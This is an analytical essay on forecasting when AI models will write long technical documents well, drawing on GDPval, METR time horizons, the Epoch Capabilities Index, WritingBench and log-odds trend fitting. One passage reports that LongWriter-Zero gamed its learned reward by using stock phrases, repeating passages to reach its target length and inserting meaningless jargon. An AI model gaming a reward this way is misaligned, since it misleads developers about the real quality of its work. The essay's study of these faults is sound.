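| Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% | October 2025 | Professionals |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | April 2026 | Not given with the scores |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | April 2026 | Not given with the scores |
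| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | April 2026 | Not given with the scores |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | April 2026 | Not given with the scores |

OpenAI published all of these scores, including those for its competitors' models. It has an interest in the outcome, although a competitor's model scored highest in its first round. The later figures come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), whose results table doesn't give a grading method. They may therefore come from OpenAI's automated grader rather than from professionals. That grader agreed with the professionals on 66% of comparisons, while the professionals agreed with each other on 71%.

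A smaller problem with the earlier scores is that they may not all count ties. The 47.6% for Claude Opus 4.1 does, but the scores for OpenAI's models come from a cost analysis in which Patwardhan and colleagues define the win rate as outright wins. If they applied that definition strictly, GPT-5 was closer to Claude than the table shows.

Neither problem easily explains a rise this large. Between GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, the score rose by about 21 points a year. Patwardhan and colleagues described the improvement in OpenAI's models as roughly linear. Extending that line gives about 54% for OpenAI's best model in April 2026, 30 points below GPT-5.5's score.

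Over the same fifteen months, the MIT survey found a gain of only 8 to 10 points a year. Part of the difference probably arises because GDPval tasks often require finished files, such as spreadsheets, slides and PDFs, and the early models made mistakes in these that were easy to fix. GPT-5 lost mainly on formatting, and more than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. Prompting it to inspect its own pages removed the squares and, together with other checks, raised its win rate by five points. A client would notice that improvement, but it doesn't affect whether the PFAS review picked the right studies.

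The MIT projections are an upper bound only if progress cannot speed up, but on GDPval it seems to have sped up.

Ties count in full for the model, so if its work and the professional's were equally good and graders declared a tie in one comparison out of ten, the model would score 55% rather than 50%. GPT-5.5 scores well above that on these tasks, assuming the grading is comparable.

The tasks are closer to a PFAS review than the MIT examples are, since the model has to deliver the finished product. In the first round, win rates were highest on tasks of under two hours and fell steadily as the tasks got longer. This is consistent with the 700-word cap having flattened the slope in the MIT survey, although the two sets of tasks differ in other ways too. GPT-5 was the strongest model on pure-text deliverables, but win rates for that format were still low overall.

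GDPval's requests are also unusually complete. A real water company might ask for "something on PFAS options before the board meeting" and expect the writer to work out the rest. In a separate experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mostly because it struggled to figure out the context.

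When professionals preferred the human's work, the most common reason was that the model hadn't fully followed the instructions. A second group of experts rated how serious GPT-5's losses were, and most often judged its work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were catastrophic, a category for errors such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud.

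A win rate counts a catastrophic report and a slightly dull one as the same loss. For the PFAS review, the rate of serious errors may well matter more than how often engineers prefer the model's version, because a wrong recommendation could leave a town with the wrong filters. The headline scores from 2026 don't include that error rate, so they don't show whether it fell as the win rate rose.

The comparisons were not perfectly blind either. OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Graders who recognised a model could have marked it up or down, and it is not known which.

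When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its current flagship, in September 2026, it published results on several tests of professional work but no GDPval score. Anyone who had chosen a GDPval score as a threshold in April would have needed a rule for what to do if the next model launched without one.

### Good scores and an unusable article

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, raises a broader objection to GDPval in *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). The article says GPT-5.2 reached parity with professionals in the months after the benchmark appeared, yet AI's effect on the economy was still muted in February 2026. It attributes this gap to developers favouring clean, closed tasks when they build benchmarks, because software can grade them quickly. This only partly describes GDPval, since people graded its first results, but its requests are certainly tidier than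 ordinary work.

Patwardhan and colleagues had in effect answered this in advance by pointing out that electricity, aeroplanes and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy. They offer GDPval as a way to measure what models can do before firms adopt them. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, so two months of small effects are very weak evidence about the quality of its work. However, one could use the same argument to excuse a gap of almost any length.

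The time spent checking may also explain some of the gap. In the same paper, professionals took an average of 109 minutes to review a model's attempt and 404 minutes to do the task from scratch. If the professional has to redo every attempt that falls short, GPT-5 makes the whole process only 1.12 times as fast. With a success rate of 84.9%, the same formula gives a speedup of about 2.3 times. That would save a lot of time, but much less than the model's drafting speed suggests. The formula also leaves out the effects of errors that the reviewer misses.

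A more direct test of a document is whether an expert would use it. The Epoch AI article describes one such test, in which its author asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write a piece he had already published, on how well people had forecast AI progress in 2025. Claude received the survey questions, the outcomes, all the results and several earlier articles as a guide to style, so it didn't need to come up with an idea or collect any data.

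The first draft had no graphs or links to sources, and it left out some of the survey's questions. It described the survey's participants only near the end. To explain why forecasters had underestimated progress on a cybersecurity benchmark, it claimed without support that the field had received less public attention than coding or maths.

The author then gave two rounds of feedback, about forty comments in all. Claude added the graphs and links, but new errors appeared, and some labels were still in the wrong part of a graph. The article still had stilted prose, inaccuracies and unexplained terms. It was readable, but had so many small faults that he would rather have rewritten it from scratch.

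This result comes from one article and one judge, who knew which text was Claude's and compared it with his own. He also spent no more than an hour on the experiment, and Anthropic has since released several stronger models. The result still deserves some weight because the task is much closer to long-form technical writing than most GDPval tasks are.

The article's score would also depend on the standard used. On the MIT scale, it would have scored 4 to 6 if its faults were worth correcting, and 3 or less if rewriting it was quicker. On GDPval, it would have counted as a loss to the human version, and the score would not have shown how close it came. The author gave a 5% chance that a model would meet his standard by the end of 2026, with two rounds of comments allowed, and a 50% chance by around late 2028 or early 2029. He called these dates "vibes-based" because he saw no clear trend in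 writing to extrapolate.

### Papers that specialists review

Research papers are the strictest test, because reviewers want the work to be new as well as correct and clear. This strictness is also a drawback for a forecast about writing, because reviewers can reject a paper for a flawed experiment or for being impossible to follow, even if the rest of the work is good.

In 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI submitted three papers written by its AI Scientist-v2 system to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers knew that some submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones. They accepted one of the three, and Sakana withdrew it before publication, as it had agreed with the organisers beforehand. Workshops accept a much larger share of submissions than the main conference, and Sakana's own researchers judged none of the three papers good enough for the main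 conference.

Sakana also found embarrassing citation errors. For example, the system credited a well-known type of neural network to a 2016 work instead of the 1997 paper that introduced it. Unlike the limited scientific contribution, which is a fault of the research, this error is a fault of the writing and would be one even in a review with no new research. Acceptance evidently doesn't guarantee that reviewers have checked every reference.

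*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) tested agents, which are models that work through a task on their own using software tools, on research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors, who knew the subject better than any ordinary reviewer, rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

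Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and the authors may have been biased toward their own way of answering the question. Still, engineering was evidently not the main obstacle. A rejection by itself doesn't show whether the agents made poor research decisions or explained good ones badly, so these two results aren't clear evidence of bad writing.

The Epoch experiment separates the two more cleanly, though its article was much less ambitious than a research paper. The survey was finished and the results were known, so the odd structure, stilted prose and undefined terms were faults of writing alone. Yet the author thought that, in many ways, data analysis, graphs and missing context about his preferences held Claude back more than its prose did. If he is right, better analysis could improve a model's documents considerably even if its sentences stayed the same.

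In mathematics, it is possible to check the research before judging the writing. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Once a proof passes, the theorem as stated in Lean is correct, but a mathematician must still judge whether it matters, whether the manuscript states the same theorem, and whether a reader can follow the argument. OpenAI says that the results without such proofs could contain errors. The manuscripts are so recent that mathematicians have hardly had time to read them, let alone judge the exposition carefully.

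## Is writing improving as fast as reasoning?

Forecasters have long series of scores for maths, programming and other reasoning tasks, with new results every few weeks. For long technical documents, they have only scattered results from new benchmarks, several of which have already changed judges. Assuming that writing improves at the same rate as reasoning works only if progress in reasoning carries over to writing, and the evidence suggests that only part of it does.

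### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark rarely lasts long enough to show a trend over several years. According to Epoch AI, the first version of GPT-4 (March 2023) scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, which left later models little room to improve. It scored only 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of much harder competition problems. GPT-5 scored 91% on OTIS Mock AIME in August 2025, so that benchmark also has little room left to show improvement.

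Epoch AI gets around this by joining many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The version that Epoch AI currently publishes combines 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models. It rests on a formula for how well a model should do on a benchmark:

expected score = σ(a × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, which becomes its ECI score. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. σ converts log-odds into a share between 0 and 1, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Many models have scores on both older and newer benchmarks, so GPT-4 and GPT-5 can be placed on the same scale even if they have few benchmarks in common. The units are arbitrary and are set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

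According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. The best models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year. In another Epoch AI analysis, which split the series by date instead, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards.

In early September 2026, just before GPT-6 Astra came out, Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 162.5. That is 12.5 points above GPT-5, which came out ten months before Claude Fable 5, so the pace of improvement had not slowed. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which includes several rivals, but this uncertainty matters little for a two-year trend.

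The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) mostly measures skills other than writing. Its 59 benchmarks mainly cover maths, code, science questions, games and computer use. Only one, Lech Mazur Writing, has writing in its name, though GDPval and a deep research benchmark also involve some writing. If models stopped getting better at long documents, the ECI would probably keep rising at nearly the same rate.

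### METR's time horizons

The other main series is METR's. METR first times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve of its success rate against task length. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5.

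The paper that introduced the measure, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) mentions that this may have sped up to every four months in 2024. In January 2026, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 3-fold in a year, compared with 8-fold for four months and 17-fold for 89 days. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, so 89 days is probably a little too short.

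METR now warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few long tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks the model usually fails as well as tasks it usually completes, and the best models now complete most of METR's tasks. A few lucky or unlucky runs on the longest tasks can therefore move the estimate by hours.

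The human times are uncertain too. METR (2026) estimates that correcting them might cut frontier models' horizons by about 30%, but cannot rule out a cut anywhere from 0% to 60%.

METR added the warning in May 2026, along with a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. In mid-August, METR still had no horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. The series is a good record up to early 2026, but it can't show whether the fast doubling has continued since. The series is also one of the 59 benchmarks in the ECI, so any agreement between the two is partly due to this overlap.

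METR reports similar exponential trends across domains but very different horizons. METR (2026) puts horizons for maths close to those for software, and horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times shorter. If writing follows the same pattern, a forecaster could use the growth rate from software but would have to measure the starting level separately.

Two features of METR's tasks make it risky to apply even their growth rate to writing. First, a program scores the tasks, and models do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole, as they would a review. Second, METR counts a task as long only if it can't be split into independent pieces. By that standard, checking forty PFAS studies is forty short tasks. The long task is combining them into a review that uses "removal" in one sense throughout and makes a recommendation that follows from the evidence.

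### A rough comparison of rates

We can compare the MIT survey of short work answers with METR's tasks by how fast the odds of success grow. In the survey, the odds that an answer needed no edits grew by about half every year. On METR's tasks, the log-odds of success fall by about 1.08 when a task takes ten times as long, according to a comparison by Mertens and colleagues. Each doubling of the horizon therefore adds about 0.33 to the log-odds on a task of fixed length. The table applies these rates to a task on which a model now has a 50% chance of success.

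| Kind of work | Rate of progress | Chance after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Short written answers (MIT survey) | Odds grow by half a year | 60% |
| Software tasks | Horizon doubles every 7 months | 64% |
| Software tasks | Horizon doubles every 4 months | 73% |
| Professional work (GDPval, GPT-4o to GPT-5) | Log-odds rise by 1.2 a year | 77% |
| Software tasks | Horizon doubles every 89 days | 79% |

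Measured in log-odds, the short answers improved 30% to 73% as fast as software, depending on the doubling time used for software. The lower half of that range is more likely, because the MIT data on frontier models start in spring 2024, when software was probably already on the faster trend. But with only one rater per answer, disagreement between raters hides some of the improvement, so the real gap may be smaller.

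Scores on GDPval rose about as fast as those for software, but partly because of better file formatting rather than better writing. Neither set of tasks consists of long documents, and the two differ by a factor of about three, so neither supports a confident estimate of the growth rate for long technical writing.

### One ability or several

Forecasting writing from the trend in another skill would be safer if a single general ability explained all the benchmark scores. Zhu (2026) tested whether one does in *One Capability or Many?*, using the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that runs models through a fixed set of benchmarks. The main analysis covers 96 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting, that had scores on all twelve benchmarks in July 2026. The benchmarks include graduate science questions, physics, coding, instruction-following and GDPval.

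Models that do well on one of the twelve benchmarks tend to do well on the rest, with an average correlation of 0.79. Zhu used factor analysis, which estimates how few hidden quantities, or factors, could produce such a pattern. Zhu extracted three factors, and the first accounted for 74.5% of the common variance, the variation in scores that the benchmarks share.

The first factor might be large only because newer models are better at everything, for many unrelated reasons. To test this, Zhu removed the straight-line trend in release date from each benchmark's scores and repeated the analysis. The first factor's share fell by 14.9 points to 59.6%, so models of the same age still seem to differ mainly along one dimension. But the size of the drop is uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, which includes both no drop and a drop more than twice the estimate.

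Zhu also tried to predict scores on four benchmarks of professional or agentic work, each from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. Release timing and scale alone explained 46%. So if nobody has tested a new model's writing, its general scores give a sensible first guess at how its writing ranks.

The guess would probably be less accurate for writing than these figures suggest, because none of the twelve benchmarks is a dedicated writing test. When Zhu left out one of the four professional benchmarks, the other three could still help predict it, but a test of long documents would have no such similar benchmarks to help predict it.

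A more basic problem is that correlations don't measure how fast scores improve. Suppose that, over several generations of models, maths scores rise from 10% to 90% while writing scores rise in step from 50% to 58%. The correlation is perfect, even though maths improved by ten times as many points. Zhu rescaled every benchmark to the same average and spread before the analysis, which is standard practice but removes this difference. The factor analysis is therefore evidence that better models tend to write better, but not that writing improves as fast as reasoning.

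WritingBench provides actual writing scores for a small check. The table pairs results that Wu and colleagues report for ten models with the models' ECI scores. The last column gives the rating from the head-to-head comparisons that the researchers used to evaluate LongWriter-Zero.

| Model | ECI | WritingBench (out of 10) | Head-to-head rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 115.4 | 6.35 | 445 |
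| Llama-3.3-70B | 127.4 | 7.01 | 570 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 129.1 | 7.90 | 911 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 129.4 | 8.16 | 947 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 133.1 | 7.95 | 1,236 |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 133.4 | 8.37 | 1,029 |
| o1-preview | 135.8 | 8.15 | 1,080 |
| Qwen3-235B | 139.6 | 8.68 | 1,343 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 139.7 | 8.55 | 1,343 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 142.3 | 8.60 | 1,185 |

The correlation with the ECI is 0.92 for WritingBench and 0.90 for the head-to-head ratings, though the two weak Llama models account for some of that. One exception is OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models. It is 6.4 points above GPT-4o on the ECI, or nearly half a year of progress at the frontier, but their WritingBench scores are practically identical. Its writing may still have improved, since the head-to-head judge preferred it to GPT-4o. WritingBench scores also seem to depend mostly on form, so they might not reflect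 an improvement in content.

### Why writing might lag

The main argument that writing is improving more slowly than reasoning is that good writing is harder to reward in training. Reinforcement learning scores a huge number of outputs, so the scoring has to be quick as well as hard to fool. A program can run code against tests or compare a maths answer with the correct one, but a specialist might need days to judge whether the model chose the right studies for the PFAS review.

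Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is consistent with this argument. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures of progress and tested how well the curves predicted later results. The ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of maths benchmarks showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines fitted these three measures best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The three measures concentrate on programming and maths, and Epoch AI warns that tasks whose answers are harder to verify may not have sped up in the same way.

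Progress on the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, did not accelerate, even though software can grade it. Models have five attempts to submit working code and can't use external tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused their training on this kind of setting. If so, fast progress requires both answers that software can check and training on the task. The series includes only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a modest acceleration could have gone undetected.

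The argument also applies to some parts of a document more than others. Software can open a cited page, recalculate a total or flag two definitions of the same term. Developers could reward models for passing these checks, and citations and consistency might then improve about as fast as code. Choosing the five studies that should decide the purchase is much harder to reward. Reviews might therefore become reliable in their details before they become good at selecting studies.

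### Training with learned rewards

When writing has no answer key, developers can also train a model to score it. LongWriter-Zero, for example, uses a quality reward learned from human preferences. Its length reward is simpler. A language model predicts a suitable range, such as 2,700 to 3,300 words for a 3,000-word essay, and texts outside that range get a lower reward.

During training, LongWriter-Zero wrote several texts for each request. Wu and colleagues compared each text with the others in its group on length, format and quality, then averaged the three results with equal weight. Training made the model more likely to produce texts that scored above the group average.

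Reinforcement learning worked better than training on examples of good writing. From the same 32-billion-parameter starting model, reinforcement learning led to a head-to-head rating of 1,221, compared with 964 for training on examples. When the researchers first trained the starting model further on long texts, the ratings were 1,447 and 971, so the extra training made a large difference only with reinforcement learning. The final model scored 8.69 on WritingBench, slightly above every model in the table.

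Three annotators with undergraduate degrees also compared LongWriter-Zero's texts with those of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. They declared more ties than the model judge but still preferred its texts overall. Writing seems able to improve a lot under reinforcement learning without an answer key, which weakens the argument that it improves more slowly than reasoning.

It is less clear how far this extends to technical writing, because the rewards leave out detailed factual accuracy and annotators of this kind couldn't be expected to catch a wrong claim about water chemistry. The long texts used for the extra training were 40% Chinese novels, 5% industry reports and 1% academic papers.

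Wu and colleagues also found that LongWriter-Zero's planning grew during training and then levelled off, whereas in maths, models seem able to keep benefiting from longer reasoning before they answer. The researchers think extra planning adds little once a model has done enough to write well. But LongWriter-Zero's training didn't reward it for spending more steps checking facts. With a reward for correct citations, longer reasoning might well keep helping.

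Learned rewards also have weaknesses that a model can exploit during training, and Wu and colleagues describe three examples:

- The model often began with stock phrases such as "Early morning...", because the quality reward favoured them.
- It reached its target length by repeating passages with slight changes, which the repetition penalty didn't always catch.
- It inserted sophisticated-sounding terms where they added no meaning.

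The last habit would be especially bad in a technical review. A model judge can rate a paragraph as expert because it is full of terms like "adsorption kinetics", even if nothing in it helps an engineer choose a filter. The researchers added stronger checks, which reduced these problems but did not eliminate them. Developers who train models on learned rewards may therefore see the reward rise faster than the quality of the writing.

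### What happened with GPT-5.2

There is little direct evidence that model developers have traded writing for reasoning, but Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described one example. At a town hall for developers, someone asked him about complaints that GPT-5.2's writing was "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with GPT-4.5's. He answered, "I think we just screwed that up," according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He said OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that he hoped later versions would write much better than GPT-4.5. Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman admits GPT-5.2’s writing quality was “screwed up” by OpenAI* (2026) dates the town hall to 26 January 2026.

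Epoch AI scores GPT-4.5 at 137.6 on the ECI and GPT-5.2 at 153.3. That gap of nearly 16 points equals more than a year of frontier progress, but OpenAI's chief executive accepted that the newer model wrote worse. GPT-5.2 also reached parity with professionals on GDPval, according to the Epoch AI article on automating jobs. A forecast of its writing ability based on either score would have missed the problem that users complained about.

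But this is one remark about one release, and it reflects user complaints rather than a blind comparison of texts. The complaints weren't specifically about long documents either. Search Engine Journal notes that OpenAI's announcement listed technical writing among the improvements in GPT-5.2 Instant, a version of the same model, so technical documents may have improved while the prose became less pleasant to read. Altman also said that OpenAI chose where to put its limited effort, and it can reverse that choice. If that choice caused the lag, the gap could close within a release or two, much as the 2,000-word ceiling disappeared once developers changed the training examples.

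## How is a trend turned into a date?

A forecaster fits a curve to past scores, extends it and finds the date when it crosses the threshold. For example, in the MIT survey of short work answers, Mertens and colleagues found that frontier models' answers to 90-minute tasks needed no edits about 60% of the time in spring 2024 and 70% in summer 2025.

Reasonable curves through these two points reach 95% anywhere from 2028 to 2033.

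### Log-odds and the logistic curve

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A success rate of 60% gives odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and 70% gives 2.33. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A 50% chance has log-odds of 0. The value is 0.41 at 60%, 0.85 at 70%, 2.20 at 90%, 2.94 at 95% and 4.60 at 99%. Going from 95% to 99% therefore takes about four times as much progress on this scale as going from 50% to 60%, and 100% is infinitely far away. The formula for converting log-odds back into a probability is:

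p = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

When the log-odds rise in a straight line, the percentage follows an S-shaped logistic curve, which researchers often call a sigmoid. The percentage climbs slowly at first, fastest at 50%, and more and more slowly as it nears 100%.

The shape suits benchmarks that mix easy and hard tasks, because a weak model solves only the easiest and a strong one has only the hardest left to gain. It also follows from the formula METR uses for a model's chance of completing a task:

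log-odds of success = β × (ln h − ln t)

The log-odds that a model succeeds at a task are β(ln h − ln t), where h is the model's 50% time horizon, t is the length of the task, and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If h doubles at regular intervals, ln h rises in a straight line, and so do the log-odds of success on any task. An exponential trend in time horizons and an S-shaped trend in scores can therefore describe the same progress.

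### Three curves through two points

The midpoints of the two survey quarters are 1.25 years apart. A straight line through the two survey results rises by 8 percentage points a year and passes 100% in May 2029.

On the log-odds scale, the success rate rises from 0.405 to 0.847, or about 0.353 a year. The start of 2030 is 4.375 years after the second point, so the projected log-odds are 0.847 + 4.375 × 0.353, or 2.39, which is a success rate of 92%.

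A third option is to assume that the failure rate falls by the same fraction every year. It fell from 40% to 30% in fifteen months, a cut of a quarter. At that rate, it halves about every three years.

| Curve | Start of 2030 | Reaches 95% | Reaches 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 105% (impossible) | Autumn 2028 | Spring 2029 |
| Straight line in log-odds | 92% | Mid-2031 | Early 2036 |
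| Failure rate halves every 3 years | 89% | Mid-2033 | Mid-2040 |
| Failure rate halves every 2.5 years | 91% | Early 2032 | Late 2037 |

The last row shows how much the date depends on the halving time. A halving time of 2.5 years would fit the data if the success rate in spring 2024 had been just under 58% instead of 60%. That change makes the date for 99% two and a half years earlier.

The two kinds of curve that stay below 100% make different assumptions about the last few failures. Between the two survey points, the failure rate fell by about 21% a year. Under the third method, it keeps falling at that pace for ever. Under the log-odds line, the decline speeds up to nearly 30% a year once the success rate is above 95%. Data between 60% and 70% can't show which is right, because the two curves barely differ in that range. The last failures might disappear quickly if they share a cause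 that developers can fix, or slowly if they are the strangest cases and each needs its own solution.

### Strict thresholds

The survey percentages are estimates, and small errors in them change the date a lot. The next table uses the line in log-odds but moves each point by two percentage points, in opposite directions.

| Success rates in 2024 and 2025 | Reaches 80% | Reaches 95% | Reaches 99% |
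|---|---|---|---|
| 58% and 72% | Mid-2026 | August 2029 | End of 2032 |
| 60% and 70% | Early 2027 | Mid-2031 | Early 2036 |
| 62% and 68% | August 2028 | Start of 2036 | Late 2043 |

The dates span two years for the 80% threshold, more than six for 95%, and nearly eleven for 99%. A forecaster who wants a date within a year or two should choose a threshold close to the scores models already reach. If only a strict threshold matters, the forecast should be a range of years.

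Thresholds for long documents can be stricter than they look. Suppose the PFAS review makes 100 factual claims and errors occur independently. For half of such reviews to contain no errors, the model has to get each claim right 99.3% of the time, a per-claim target that belongs in the right-hand column of the table. Errors in real documents tend to cluster, which makes the target somewhat easier, though still strict.

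The date also depends on the curve's ceiling. A logistic curve normally levels off at 100%, but graders sometimes reject good work. If they wrongly rejected one perfect answer in twenty, no model could score above 95%. A logistic curve with that ceiling, fitted to the same 60% and 70%, never reaches 95%, and it reaches 90% in spring 2030 instead of mid-2029.

Besides the 50% time horizon, METR publishes a stricter 80% horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. METR cautions that the two aren't fully independent estimates, because both come from one logistic curve with only two adjustable numbers. The 80% horizon depends heavily on the assumed shape of that curve, and if success doesn't fall off that way, it could be wrong even when the 50% horizon is right.

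### Forecasting in two steps

A new benchmark may have scores for only a handful of frontier models, too few for a reliable trend over time. Forecasters can instead predict a general measure of capability from the release date, then predict the benchmark score from that measure. The first step can use years of data. The second can use every model tested on the benchmark, including weak ones, because it depends on how the score rises with capability, not on when each model came out.

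Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six versions of this idea. Each version started from either a model's release date or the amount of computing used to train it, and predicted the benchmark score directly, through the model's Elo rating, or through a number called PC-1. Elo ratings came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. PC-1 is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between models. A straight line related date or computing to Elo or PC-1, and all six versions used a logistic curve for the final step to the benchmark score.

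The researchers then backtested the methods by fitting them to older models and checking the predictions against newer ones. They sorted 38 models into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the first group and tested it on the second, then fitted it to the first two and tested it on the third, and so on. The table gives the typical error, in percentage points, for frontier models across six benchmarks.

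| Route to the benchmark score | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The extra step cut the error by a quarter to a third in forecasts from release dates. It doesn't always help, as forecasting from computing power through Elo gave by far the worst result. The backtests also covered very short periods, some only two months, so an 8-point error in them is a poor guide to the error in a forecast several years ahead. The survey's logistic curve reaches 87% in mid-2028 and 95% in mid-2031, so an error of 8 points there can shift the date by about three years.

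Pimpale and colleagues used release date and Elo for their actual forecasts, because nearly every frontier model had an Elo rating. One target was SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems, graded by running tests on the model's fixes. Scores depend strongly on elicitation, which means getting better results from a model through better software, prompts and extra computing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with the researchers' simple software and 62.2% with the best public system that used it.

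In February 2025 they forecast that frontier models would reach 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation by January 2026. (The paper's introduction gives 55% and 85%.) They expected models to reach 90% around March 2026 with high elicitation (95% interval: October 2025 to September 2027) and in January 2028 with low elicitation. All their intervals extended further after the central estimate than before it, as expected from a curve that flattens near the top.

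The forecast for high elicitation is hard to judge because the benchmark is flawed. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often got wrong. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. Those problems make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model that fixed every bug correctly could score only about 84%. To score 87%, it would have to write some fixes in exactly the form the faulty tests require. A model could do this if it had seen those problems in training, and the audit found that frontier models had seen some of the benchmark's problems.

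Pimpale and colleagues had assumed a ceiling of 100%, so this is the ceiling problem from the survey example on a real benchmark. The low-elicitation forecast avoids part of the problem because 54% is well below any plausible ceiling. But it applies only to models run with simple software and limited to 50 messages and 2 million tokens per problem. Company announcements can't be used to check it because they usually report the best result a developer could get.

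The two-step method also needs a general measure that stays meaningful over time. An Elo rating describes a model only relative to the others in the same pool, and the pool keeps changing. Ho, Denain and colleagues built a more stable scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and it became the basis for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They fitted the index's logistic formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older language test, to 0 and its steepness to 1.

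The fit uses no release dates. When Ho and colleagues later plotted capability against time, the frontier still rose in a nearly straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Extending the line gave roughly 4.4 units by October 2028, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5.

Frontier models have kept up with this forecast so far. On the rescaled ECI, 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year, with the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the reference. At that rate, frontier models would have gained 11 points in the ten months after GPT-5, and they gained 12.5.

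The forecast date for reaching a capability score of 4.4 is much firmer than any description of the work a model could then do. Ho and colleagues translate that score into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. But their published conversion formula gives about 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks around the clock or nearly a year of 40-hour working weeks.

A break in the trend would also make the forecast wrong. Ho and colleagues chose September 2024 as a hard case, and a line drawn then would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress because reasoning models arrived just afterwards. In simulations, their method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the runs in which the pace had not changed, so forecasters who revise their dates at every apparent acceleration will often do so for no reason.

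The ten models with both ECI and WritingBench scores illustrate the second step for writing. If full marks count as 100%, each ECI point adds about 0.05 to the log-odds of the WritingBench score. The fitted curve predicts 9.5 out of 10 for Claude Fable 5, which has an ECI of 162.5, and 9.7 after another year of progress at the current pace. Both predictions are far beyond the data, since the strongest of the ten models has an ECI of only 142.3, and the critic that grades WritingBench may never give marks that high. A two-step forecast is easy to calculate, but there is no good benchmark for long technical writing to use in the second step.

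### Fitting the best models instead of the average

Most models are not at the frontier, so an ordinary curve fitted to all of them describes a typical model. If the curve is fitted only to record-holders, a single lucky or contaminated result can move the whole curve. As a compromise, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used thousands of open-weight models on six benchmarks to fit a logistic curve that 98% of models should fall below.

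The fitting procedure penalizes a score above the curve 49 times as heavily as a score the same distance below. This pushes the curve up until only about one model in fifty lies above it. The curve's floor and ceiling are also adjustable, so it can level off below 100%.

The curve's horizontal axis is the computing used to train the underlying model, not the date, so a forecaster who wanted a date would also need to forecast how much computing developers will use. The study by Zhang and colleagues is still useful here because it divided the models into four periods between mid-2022 and March 2025 and tested whether a curve fitted to one period held for the next.

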